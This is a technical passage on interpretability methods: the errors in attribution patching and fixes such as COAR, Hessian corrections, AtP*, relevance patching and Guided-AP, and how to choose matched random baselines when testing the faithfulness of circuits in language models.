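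Ameisen and colleagues describe the results across prompts as "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations. The experiments support the direction of the edges and the division into paths, but they are weaker evidence about size. In at least one case study, the team applied each change over the range of layers that suppressed the answer most, so the measured effects are closer to maximum than typical values. They also held attention patterns fixed during the interventions, so the measurements exclude any effect that works by changing where the model attends.

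### Why single effects don't add up

Scores that are perfectly calibrated for single components can still be miscalibrated for a set of components, such as a circuit. The toy network, whose output is $4c(a + b - ab)$, shows this. With everything intact, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $4c(1-b) = 0$. The gradient is also 0 for B and for the inert components, and it is 4 for C. Each ablation changes a state from 1 to 0, so these gradients are also the attribution scores.

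Ablating the ten components one at a time gives the same ten numbers, so the correlations are 1, the mean error is 0, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. But removing A and B together causes a drop of 4, although their scores add up to 0. A method that keeps every component with a score above 0 would return C alone, which has a sufficiency of 0.

The difference between a joint effect and the sum of the single effects is the interaction:

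$$I(A,B) = s(\{A,B\}) - s(\{A\}) - s(\{B\})$$

The interaction between A and B is 4. An interaction is positive when either component is enough on its own, and adding up the single effects then underestimates the loss from removing both. It is negative when both components are needed. In the AND gate that Chen and colleagues built, removing either head causes a loss of 1 and removing both also causes a loss of 1, so the sum of 2 is too high. The sum is right only when the contributions are additive.

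Barez and colleagues write their formulas for any set $S$, so a researcher can apply them to a whole circuit once the circuit has its own score. The simplest way to get that score is to add up the members' scores, which assumes that the members don't interact. The later MLP blocks of GPT-2 small suggest how wrong this assumption can be, because IOI depends on them as a group but not individually.

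### Fitting scores to random ablations

Instead of scoring components one at a time, one can remove many at once and look for the scores that best predict the results. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. It works in three steps for each input:

1. Draw a random subset containing a fixed fraction of the components, such as 5%.
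2. Ablate the subset, record the model's output, and repeat for many subsets.
3. Fit one weight per component and a constant by linear regression.

If $R$ is the set of ablated components and $f(x,R)$ the output on input $x$, the fitted model is

$$f(x,R) \approx b + \sum_{i \notin R} w_i$$

so the weight $w_i$ is the predicted loss from removing component $i$, whatever else is missing.

Suppose we ablate each component of the toy network independently with probability one half. A contributes 4 only when C is intact and B is ablated, which happens a quarter of the time, so its weight is 1. B's weight is also 1. C contributes 4 only when A or B is intact, which happens three quarters of the time, so its weight is 3. The inert components have weight 0.

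| Removed | Actual loss | Sum of single effects | Sum of regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A and B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A and C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Unlike single effects, regression distinguishes A and B from the inert components. Over all eight combinations of A, B and C, its predictions correlate at 0.86 with the actual losses, compared with 0.77 for single effects. But it is less accurate than single effects for A alone and for C alone. It replaces one large error with several smaller ones, which lowers the mean squared error from 2 to 1 but raises the mean absolute error from 0.5 to 0.75. These errors remain because a linear formula can't represent the rule that either A or B is enough.

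The weights also depend on the ablation probability. If it is 10% instead of 50%, B is rarely ablated, so A's weight falls from 1 to 0.36. As the probability approaches 0, each weight approaches the effect of ablating that component alone. A COAR score therefore describes a component's average importance at a particular ablation probability.

Shah and colleagues tested their scores on random subsets that they had not used in the fitting. In their main experiments, the components were filters or rows of weights in image classifiers, and they ablated these by setting them to zero. The output was the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. For each image, they computed the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual outputs across subsets. This is a third design, alongside correlation across components and across inputs.

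In a ResNet-50 with 22,720 components, the weights were fitted to 100,000 random ablations. With 5% of the components removed, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs. The best alternative, which used the effect of removing each component alone, reached 0.34. Squaring these correlations suggests that the two methods explain roughly 42% and 12% of the variation.

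The 0.34 is more important for circuit research because those scores were exact measurements of single effects, with no gradient approximation, and still predicted joint effects poorly. Shah and colleagues note that this alternative resembles activation patching, and that a gradient-based alternative they also tested resembles attribution patching. Their ablations changed parameters instead of activations, so the figures may not apply to circuits in language models. However, they report that COAR's scores were also predictive for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

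Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model isn't guaranteed in advance to work for networks with many interactions. Its accuracy declined gradually when they removed more components than they had in fitting it. For a smaller classifier, with the linear model fitted at 10% removal, the correlation was 0.74 when they removed 10% of components, 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%.

COAR's main drawback is the compute it requires. It used between 50,000 and 200,000 ablations in the three main experiments, whereas attribution patching needs one backward pass. COAR still beat the alternatives with two to five times fewer ablations, but even that takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

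The fitted scores also helped to choose which components to remove. To lower the ResNet-50's accuracy on the class "chain-link fence", Shah and colleagues used the scores to select eight components. Zeroing these reduced accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy intact. Another network had been trained on altered data, so that adding a blue square to any image could trigger the answer "airplane". Removing 25 components chosen by their scores raised accuracy on images with the square from 37% to 84%. These edits required the scores to identify the right components, but not to predict exactly how much accuracy would change.

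Random subsets are used here to fit and test the scores, not to provide a baseline for a circuit. They are also a lenient test for redundancy, because with 5% of the components removed, any particular pair is missing together in only about one subset in 400. A method could be wrong about a pair like A and B and still have a high average correlation. To find a circuit's joint effect, researchers should ablate the whole circuit and measure the effect.

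## Why attribution scores miss, and how they are corrected

Attribution patching assumes that the behaviour metric changes at a constant rate as an activation moves from its clean value to its corrupted one. The rate can vary greatly, and this variation causes most of the error in attribution scores.

### The error as a Taylor expansion

Let $h$ be a component's clean activation and $\delta$ the change that patching makes to it. Expanding the metric around $h$ to second order gives

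$$M(h+\delta) = M(h) + \nabla M^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The measured effect $s$ is the loss $M(h) - M(h+\delta)$, so each term changes sign:

$$s = \underbrace{-\nabla M^\top \delta}_{\text{attribution score } a} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta - \Phi(\delta)$$

The first term is the attribution score. In the second, $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. The product $\delta^\top H \delta$ is the curvature along the patch. It is halved because the slope changes steadily along the patch, so its average differs from the starting gradient by half the total change. The remainder $\Phi$ covers changes in the curvature. If we halve the patch, the first term halves, the second falls to a quarter and the remainder to about an eighth, so large patches cause the largest errors.

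The same formula works for a set of components. In the toy network, whose output is $4c(a+b-ab)$, removing A and B moves both states from 1 to 0 and lowers the output by 4, but their attribution scores are both 0. The second derivative with respect to $a$ and $b$ together is $-4$, because the output becomes more sensitive to A as B disappears. This entry occurs twice in the Hessian, so $\delta^\top H\delta = -8$, and minus half of that is 4, the loss that the attribution scores missed.

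| Removed | First-order estimate | With the second-order term | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 8 | 4 |

In the last row, the first-order estimate is correct only because the second-order term and the remainder happen to cancel, so adding the second-order term alone makes it wrong.

### Curvature from the rest of the network

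A change in one neuron passes through all the later attention layers and MLP blocks, where most of the metric's curvature arises, so the curvature of the neuron's own activation function poorly predicts the error in its attribution score. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compared the curvature of the activation function with that of the whole metric in three model families. The two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the scores with the neuron's own curvature left errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction.

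The paper's reliability score compares the curvature term with the attribution score:

$$R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|a|}$$

A value of $R$ near 0 suggests that the attribution score is trustworthy, while a value near 1 means that the omitted term is as large as the score. On IOI, head 4.11 in GPT-2 small had an attribution score of 0.174, which ranked it 27th of 144 heads, but its measured effect was 0.765, the 7th largest. The curvature term was 0.230, so $R$ was 1.32, a clear warning that the score was unreliable. Adding the term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. That still left a remainder of 0.361, which is larger than the curvature term.

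The score is a useful but imprecise general warning signal. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. The score worked much better when the team excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or effects.

### Correcting for curvature

For an activation with 4,096 entries, the Hessian has nearly 17 million. Fortunately, we need only its product with $\delta$, which takes two steps:

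1. Compute the gradient and multiply it by $\delta$, which gives a single number.
2. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation, which gives $H\delta$.

Multiplying $H\delta$ by $\delta$ again gives the curvature along the patch. This Hessian-vector correction needs one more backward pass than attribution patching.

If the patch is large, the correction can overshoot, as it does in the last row of the toy table. The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps, recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each, and adds up the results. Each step's remainder shrinks as $1/K^3$ and there are $K$ steps, so the total remainder shrinks as $1/K^2$. When we remove A, B and C from the toy network, the estimated loss is 8 with one step, 5 with two and 4.16 with five, compared with an actual loss of 4.

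The paper tested both versions on attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table shows some of its results as top-5 relative error, which covers only the five heads with the largest measured effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
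| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The five-step correction removes most of the error on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama. On Pythia-410M, a single-step correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. Neither correction helps much on factual recall.

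To save compute, the paper proposes Screen-Flag-Fix, which scores every component with attribution patching, flags those with a high $R$, and corrects only the flagged ones. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 preserved 97% of the full correction's benefit with 28% of the compute. In a separate test on three models, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7 to 19% of components and reduced the median error by 10 to 30%.

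The numerator of $R$ is the curvature term, so computing $R$ for every component already gives the one-step correction for all of them. Flagging therefore saves work only if the fix takes more compute than the one-step correction, as the multi-step version or an actual patch does.

The compute required also depends on whether one calculates the curvature separately for each component. The paper describes a shortcut that perturbs all components at once and reads every correction from the same product. Each correction then mixes the component's own curvature with its interactions with other components. In the toy network, the shortcut would raise A's score from 0 to 2, although removing A alone changes nothing.

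### Integrated gradients

Attribution patching can also start from the ablated state and estimate the effect of restoring components. In the toy network, restoring any single component from that state has no effect, so every gradient is 0 and the method estimates no effect, even though restoring all the components raises the output by 4.

Integrated gradients avoids relying on either end of the path. It averages the gradient over many points on the straight line between the two states and multiplies the average by the change in activation. On this line, all the toy network's states equal the same number $t$, which rises from 0 to 1:

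$$\text{A and B: } \int_0^1 4t(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3} \text{ each} \qquad\qquad \text{C: } \int_0^1 4(2t - t^2)\,dt = \tfrac{8}{3}$$

The inert components get 0, so the scores add up to 4, the total change in output. Integrated gradients scores always add up to the total change if the average is accurate enough. But removing A alone leaves the output unchanged, removing C alone lowers it by 4, and removing A and B together lowers it by 4 rather than by 4/3, the sum of their scores. Scores that add up to the total therefore need not match the effect of ablating any one component or any particular set.

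Since 2024, researchers have applied integrated gradients to circuit edges using a method called EAP-IG. It moves all the activations together, so ten steps take ten forward and backward passes per prompt, however many edges the model has. The drawback is that each edge's score includes its interactions with the other edges.

One can instead move a single head along its own path while every other activation keeps its clean value. With enough steps, this gives the head's measured effect exactly. But ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while activation patching would measure the same effects exactly in about a thousand forward passes.

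*When Attribution Patching Lies* compared its own correction with this single-head version. On IOI in Pythia-410M, the five-step correction had an error of 18.0%, statistically tied with the 17.3% for integrated gradients with ten steps, which used the same compute. Integrated gradients with 35 steps had an error of 18.5% and used 3.5 times as much compute as the correction, and the paper counts this comparison as a win for its correction.

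More steps should have brought the estimates closer to the measured effects, but the error stayed near 18%. This suggests that the estimates and the measurements differed in some other way, perhaps in the details of the intervention. The same could explain why both methods remain near 41% on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B.

### Fixes for saturation and cancellation

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) offered an earlier remedy for particular failures. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs, far too many to patch individually, so the paper used attribution scores to decide which components to patch first. Each overestimated component wastes a run, but an underestimated one may never be patched. The paper identified two common causes of underestimation.

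The first problem is saturation. Attention weights come from a softmax, which is nearly flat when a head already puts almost all its attention on one token. The gradient there is close to 0, even if patching would move the attention to another token. Kramár and colleagues compute the patched attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the computation after them. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two forward passes.

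The second is cancellation, where a component's direct effect on the output nearly offsets its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If attribution patching overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, its total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To disrupt such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, compute a new score each time, and average the absolute values. This takes one backward pass per layer. The averaged scores also lose their sign, so they can rank components but can't show whether a component helps or harms.

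The combined method, AtP\*, found the most important components with less compute than plain attribution patching in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Most of the improvement on attention came from recomputing the attention weights. The fix for cancellation helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on another.

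They also estimate how large an effect the method could have missed. They patch random subsets of components, compare the results for subsets with and without each low-ranked component, and derive an upper bound on its effect at a chosen confidence level. This assumes that effects roughly add up, so the bound can fail for components like A and B that replace each other.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that its one-step correction reduced the error on attention heads in Pythia-410M by 77%, compared with 34% for AtP\*. The comparison may understate how well the original AtP\* works, because the team had to write their own version and they describe the fix for cancellation differently from Kramár and colleagues.

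### Relevance patching

Relevance patching keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a different slope. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes this slope from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. On the backward pass, layer-wise relevance propagation treats certain quantities, such as the scaling factor in normalisation layers, as constants.

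Relevance patching also holds a factor fixed inside neurons. GELU, a common activation function, multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ that rises from 0 to 1. Near $x = -0.75$ the function reaches its lowest point, so its gradient is almost 0, but $\Phi(x)$ is about 0.23. If a patch moves $x$ from there to 1, the output rises by 1.01. The gradient predicts almost no change, while relevance patching predicts $0.23 \times 1.75$, or about 0.40. For a very small patch, the gradient is more accurate because the function is nearly flat there. Relevance patching is not mathematically guaranteed to be more accurate, so the case for it rests on experiments.

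On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP blocks, with the same amount of compute as attribution patching. The gains for attention outputs were smaller, possibly because the standard rule for attention treats the attention weights as constants. This leaves out any effect a component has by changing where later heads attend, which is how some heads in the IOI circuit work.

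Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also built circuits from learned features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. When run alone, these circuits reproduced the model's behavior about as well as circuits found by integrated gradients with ten steps.

### Learning the error from a few measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* introduces Guided-AP, which doesn't model the network's curvature at all. It patches a few components and uses their errors to correct the rest. For one prompt and one layer of neurons, it works as follows:

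1. Score every neuron with attribution patching and sort the neurons by the size of their scores into eight equal groups.
2. Patch 64 neurons, chosen at random in equal numbers from each group, and record the difference between measured effect and score.
3. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest scores.
4. Keep the measured effects for all 256 patched neurons, and add the median difference from step 2 to every other score.

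Guided-AP relies on the fact that errors within a prompt tend to have the same sign. The main alternative uses the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest scores. Compared with that alternative, Guided-AP's mean error was 17 to 26% lower on three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, and 14 to 18% lower in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The random sample matters, because mean error rose in eight of nine settings when the team estimated the shift from the neurons with the largest scores instead.

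The table compares several methods on Gemma-2-9B. Errors are a percentage of the summed absolute effects, and times are seconds per layer.

| Method | IOI: error | IOI: time | Factual recall: error | Factual recall: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 | 1.83% | 0.28 |
| Patching the largest scores | 1.29% | 2.61 | 1.73% | 1.29 |
| One-step correction | 1.32% | 18.69 | 1.76% | 18.70 |
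| Five-step correction | 1.31% | 169.23 | 1.76% | 169.15 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 | 1.23% | 1.30 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125.24 | 0% | 53.43 |

The table doesn't show which method is more accurate for a given neuron, because the one-step and five-step corrections were applied to only 256 neurons, whereas Guided-AP adjusted the whole layer. The five-step correction took longer for 256 neurons than patching all 14,336. Both researchers who developed that correction also worked on Guided-AP, so they had no obvious reason to make the correction look slow. Patching a short list of suspect components is faster than correcting their scores, and it gives exact results.

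Guided-AP is less useful for only selecting components for a circuit. It and its main competitor both found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so most of the gain came from the many neurons with small effects. Part of the shared error may also come from rounding, because every measured effect subtracts the same clean-run score, and a rounding error in that score would shift all of them equally. When the final scores for the measured effects were computed at higher precision, Guided-AP's advantage on Gemma fell to between 10 and 23%.

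Over many prompts, Guided-AP can learn a separate correction for each component. The team made 1,600 measurements on 50 prompts and used each attention head's average error to correct its average score on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this lowered the error of the averages by 75 to 79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Where the corrections helped, the team estimates that they would save more computation than the measurements took after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. But on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the error rose by 52%, possibly because the measurements favoured heads with large scores, whose errors may not have been typical.

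### Accurate scores and faithful circuits

All these methods estimate the effect of changing one component while the rest of the model runs normally. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* cautions that low error in these estimates doesn't imply that a circuit is faithful when researchers intervene on its components jointly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* acknowledges that its correction doesn't by itself address completeness or minimality. There are too many joint effects to check one by one, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, before counting larger groups.

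In tests of finished circuits on the MIB benchmark, the five-step correction beat both edge attribution patching and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of six settings. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG had a higher CPR than the correction (3.29 against 2.15) and edge attribution patching had a better CMD (0.045 against 0.054).

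## Drawing random subsets matched in size and structure

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested circuits in OLMo-2-1B, a small language model with 272 components, at several stages of its training. Two versions from the final stage answered 93 to 98% of questions correctly on a simple multiple-choice task about the colours of objects. Ablating the largest circuit for this task lowered their accuracy to between 28 and 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence that the model depends on the circuit than it seems, because ablating a random set of the same size also lowered accuracy, to between 38 and 63%. With a smaller circuit, ablating the random set lowered accuracy as much as ablating the circuit.

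Almost any ablation does some damage, so even a random circuit can look somewhat necessary. A random circuit can also look sufficient if it contains most of the network, because it will reproduce much of the network's behaviour. Shi and colleagues call the rule for drawing random subsets for comparison the reference distribution. The same circuit can look outstanding or ordinary depending on which rule is used.

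### One circuit, three baselines

In the toy network, whose output is $4c(a+b-ab)$, the circuit of A and C has a necessity and sufficiency of 1. We can compare it with random pairs of components drawn in three ways. The excess is the circuit's necessity minus the random pairs' average necessity.

| Rule for drawing pairs | Possible pairs | Average necessity | Excess | Average sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
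| Any two of the ten components | 45 | 10/45 = 0.22 | 0.78 | 2/45 = 0.04 |
| One head and one MLP block | 16 | 8/16 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 2/16 = 0.13 |
| One head and one MLP block, both outside the circuit | 7 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Removing a pair stops the behaviour for ten of the 45 pairs, the nine that contain C and the pair of A and B. Only two pairs, A with C and B with C, can produce the behaviour alone.

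The first rule shows that the circuit matters more than a typical pair. The second compares the circuit with pairs of the same makeup, and the excess falls from 0.78 to 0.50 because an MLP block picked at random is C half the time. The third compares the circuit with pairs drawn from outside it, none of which is necessary, because A and C still run. All seven of these pairs include D, the only MLP block outside the circuit, so this baseline depends heavily on D.

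Real networks offer many more properties to match. Each one rules out a different uninteresting reason for a circuit's high score.

| Property matched | Explanation it rules out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Size | the circuit is simply large | used in published work |
| Connectedness | the random subsets don't link the input to the output | used in published work |
| Component type | the circuit contains more MLP blocks | used in published work |
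| Layer | the circuit lies at a more sensitive depth | used in published work |
| Size of the activations | ablating the circuit removes more of the signal | used in published work |
| Frequency of activation | the random units are mostly inactive on the task | used in a loose form |
| Number of components that an edge set touches | the random edges are scattered over more components | proposal |
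| Connectedness and layer together | the random paths run through different layers | proposal |

### Matching size alone

The simplest control is a random set of units matched to the circuit only in number. It works poorly when a few units are critical to everything the model does. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed whole layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which combines ordinary attention layers with linear ones, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Mean perplexity was about 66 times as high after removing random layers as after removing the same number of attention layers.

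Some of the five random draws included critical early layers, and those draws could account for most of the average. The comparison may therefore reflect the importance of those layers more than that of attention, so it doesn't establish that the model hardly needs its attention layers.

Shi and colleagues gradually increased the size of the random circuits, rather than matching the published circuit's size exactly, to see when they would become as faithful as the published circuit. For each comparison, they drew 100 random circuits and tested whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of them. The circuits for IOI and greater-than passed this test even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. Two circuits from much smaller models, one for completing repeated sequences (the induction task) and one for completing Python documentation (the docstring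 task), passed only until the random circuits contained about 30% of the edges.

These percentages depend partly on how many edges each behaviour needs, so they don't mean that the IOI circuit is three times as good as the docstring circuit. A random circuit performs as well once it contains every edge that the behaviour needs, and it usually has to be larger to do so if the behaviour needs many edges. Suppose that a random circuit includes each of the model's edges with probability 0.9. It will contain all of a 10-edge circuit about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), but all of a 100-edge circuit only about 0.003% of the time. The small circuit can't outperform 90% of these random circuits, because about a third of them contain it, whereas the large circuit easily can if most of its edges matter.

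Shi and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a random circuit of each size contained the published one. If only the published circuit can do the task, a random circuit should be as faithful only when it contains that circuit, so the probability of being as faithful should rise with the probability of containing it. The two probabilities matched more closely for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit. This comparison is more informative than the size at which each circuit lost its lead, because it takes the number of edges into account.

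### Random circuits on multiple-choice questions

A random circuit doesn't always score close to zero. Wu and Barez looked for circuits behind individual answers to MMLU astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and used random edges as a baseline. The circuits found by EAP-IG, an attribution method based on integrated gradients, outscored the random ones only once they reached about 100,000 edges, or 25.9% of the model. Wu and Barez attribute this to the discovery method rather than the model, since their own search found much smaller circuits that recovered a good part of the model's performance.

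Part of this baseline may come from the bounded score that they prefer. It gives 0 to any circuit that misses the model's behaviour badly in either direction, so large errors can't cancel moderate successes. For example, suppose a random circuit has a normalised score of 0.5 on one question and −0.5 on another. These average 0, which suggests that the circuit recovers nothing, but the bounded scores are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25.

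In the shared task run by Arad and colleagues, by contrast, random circuits had about the same CMD on simple multiple-choice questions as circuits that recover nothing. That benchmark used unbounded scores, which fits this explanation, but the models and questions were also different. Either way, a bounded sufficiency score of 0.25 could be ordinary for random edges, so we can't assume the baseline is 0.

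### Drawing connected circuits

A circuit has to carry information from the input to the output. If we draw edges uniformly at random, we may get a set with no complete path between the two, and such a set can't perform the task when the rest of the network is ablated.

How often this happens depends on the size of the draw. In Pythia-1.4b, each of the 24 layers has 16 heads and one MLP block, which feed into all later layers. A path can skip any layer or pass through one of its 17 components, and each component on the way adds one edge. If a draw includes each edge with probability $p$, the expected number of complete paths is therefore

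$$p\,(1+17p)^{24}$$

| Share of edges drawn | Edges | Expected number of complete paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81 | 0.0015 |
| 0.5% | 403 | 0.035 |
| 1% | 806 | 0.43 |
| 2.8% | 2,256 | 320 |

At the smallest sizes, almost no uniform draw connects the input to the output. At 2.8%, the average size of the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in this model, most draws should contain complete paths, but a rough estimate suggests that only about a tenth of the drawn edges lie on such a path. The rest start from components that the input doesn't reach, or lead to components that can't affect the output.

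Bayat Makou and colleagues compared their 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets, and every circuit beat every random set. This rules out the explanation that any set of edges of that size would perform as well. But the test is easy to pass, because most of the edges in a random set contribute nothing.

Shi and colleagues set a higher bar by building their random circuits from complete paths:

1. Start with an empty circuit.
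2. Walk at random along the model's edges from the input to the output, and add the path to the circuit.
3. Repeat until the circuit has at least the required number of edges.

Every edge in such a circuit lies on a complete path, so the comparison with the published circuit is fairer. However, random walks favour late layers. If each step chooses with equal probability among all later components, half of all walks in GPT-2 small pass through the last MLP block, because the first step past the last layer's attention heads is equally likely to land on that block or on the output. Only the first step of a walk can reach a given head in the first layer, and that step has 157 possible destinations, so one walk in 157 visits the head.

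The first MLP block, without which GPT-2 small fails at IOI, appears in only one walk in 145. A small random circuit built from such walks will usually omit it, while a published circuit may include it, or its test may leave all MLP blocks running, as Wang and colleagues' did. A better procedure might first take as many components from each layer as the published circuit has, and then draw paths through them. This proposal combines two criteria that researchers have used separately.

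Random edges also tend to connect more components than a circuit's edges do, which makes the comparison unfair when researchers keep or ablate whole components. One could avoid this by first choosing as many random components as the circuit has, then drawing edges only among those.

### The whole model or only the complement

For necessity, we also have to decide whether a random subset may include parts of the circuit. Shi and colleagues tried both options, with random circuits of the same size as the published one. Each of the four circuits from trained models did significantly more damage when knocked out than random subsets drawn from outside it. When they drew the subsets from the whole model, this held for three of the circuits but not for the docstring circuit.

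A draw from the whole model can include some of the circuit's own edges. If the circuit has a few critical edges, a random draw that includes one may do as much damage as removing the entire circuit. Suppose five edges are critical and each draw contains 10% of the model. The chance of including at least one is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, so the circuit can't do more damage than 90% of the draws. This could explain the docstring result, but Shi and colleagues didn't test it.

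The two baselines support different claims. If a circuit beats random subsets drawn from its complement, its edges matter more than the ones it leaves out. If it also beats subsets drawn from the whole model, a random selection of edges would rarely do as much damage. The docstring circuit has good support for the first claim but not the second.

Drawing from the complement can also hide that a circuit is incomplete. In the toy network, B does nothing as long as A is intact, so removing B and D looks harmless. The random baseline of 0 makes the circuit of A and C look perfect, even though it omits B, which could take A's place.

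### Matching component types

Heads and MLP blocks differ greatly in how much damage their removal does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* therefore uses what it calls a capacity-conserved control, a random set drawn from outside the circuit with the same number of components of each type. It defines necessity as the difference between the accuracy after ablating the control and the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy:

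$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{control ablated}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

For example, if the intact model is right 90% of the time, and ablating the control lowers this to 65% while ablating the circuit lowers it to 20%, necessity is (0.65 − 0.20)/0.90, or 0.50. Without the control, we would attribute a 78% relative drop in accuracy to removing the circuit. A necessity of 0 means that ablating the circuit does no more damage than ablating the control. The score can exceed 1 if ablating the control improves accuracy.

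The study covered six tasks and five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, it built a circuit from the 10% of units with the highest scores. It then kept the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. The table gives average necessity for two attribution methods, at the level of heads and MLP blocks and at the level of single neurons.

| Attribution method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
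|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Relevance patching | 0.11 | 0.50 |

These figures use zero ablation. Using mean ablation instead changed none of them by more than 0.05, so the large gap between the two methods on heads and MLP blocks doesn't depend on the replacement value.

A more serious problem with the figure of 0.56 is that a control drawn from outside the circuit can't match the circuit's composition. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads but only 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuits contain about 20 to 24 of those blocks. A matched control would need at least 20 other MLP blocks, but only two to six remain. The same problem occurs in Llama-3.2-3B, where the circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks and leaves none for the control.

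The paper's figures for circuit size and composition imply that the EAP-IG circuits contain more than half of the MLP blocks for every combination of task and model. Too few blocks therefore remain outside the circuit to build an exactly matched control in any of the 30 cases. The paper doesn't explain how it made up for the missing blocks. If it used heads instead, or a smaller control, the control probably did less damage than a proper match would have, which would make the reported necessity too high. If it reused blocks from the circuit, the reported necessity could be too low.

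In both Gemma models, the circuits found by relevance patching contain few enough MLP blocks for an exact control. Their necessity averages 0.11 and 0.08, compared with 0.47 and 0.63 for the EAP-IG circuits. The highest necessity scores therefore come from circuits for which no exact control exists. This doesn't prove that poor controls inflated those scores, since removing a circuit with fewer MLP blocks probably does less damage anyway.

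The neuron results don't have this problem. Even the largest circuit contains only about 12,000 neurons, and every model has more than 229,000, so there are plenty left to draw from, all of the same type. A random set of neurons can still be easy to beat, because its neurons may not come from the same layers as the circuit's or be equally active on the task.

### Matching layers

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected heads by where they attend, for example choosing heads that attend to the repeated name in an IOI sentence. For each group of selected heads, Xu drew ten random control groups with the same number of heads from the same layers, excluding the selected heads. Xu mean-ablated all the groups.

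The table shows some results for groups of up to five heads in three models with about a billion active parameters. It gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the standard deviation across the ten random groups. The successor task is to continue an ordered sequence, such as the days of the week.

| Task | Model | Selected heads | Random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
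| IOI | Pythia 1B | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 |
| IOI | OLMo 1B | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 |
| IOI | OLMoE 1B-7B | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |
| Greater-than | Pythia 1B | −69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Successor | Pythia 1B | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| Successor | OLMo 1B | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |

The greater-than result is clear because removing random heads from the same layers had no effect on accuracy. The last row is harder to interpret. Removing the selected heads, which are in the first layer, caused a loss of 81 points, but removing random heads from that layer caused an average loss of 57.5 points. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from disrupting the first layer rather than from removing these particular heads.

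Xu warns that controls from the first two layers vary widely and make a weak baseline. For the successor task in Pythia, the standard deviation is larger than the average loss, so removing some random groups must have done great damage and removing others very little. Ten draws are too few to estimate the average precisely in such cases. Drawing from later layers instead would only hide the problem, because part of the difference between the selected heads and the controls would then come from their depth.

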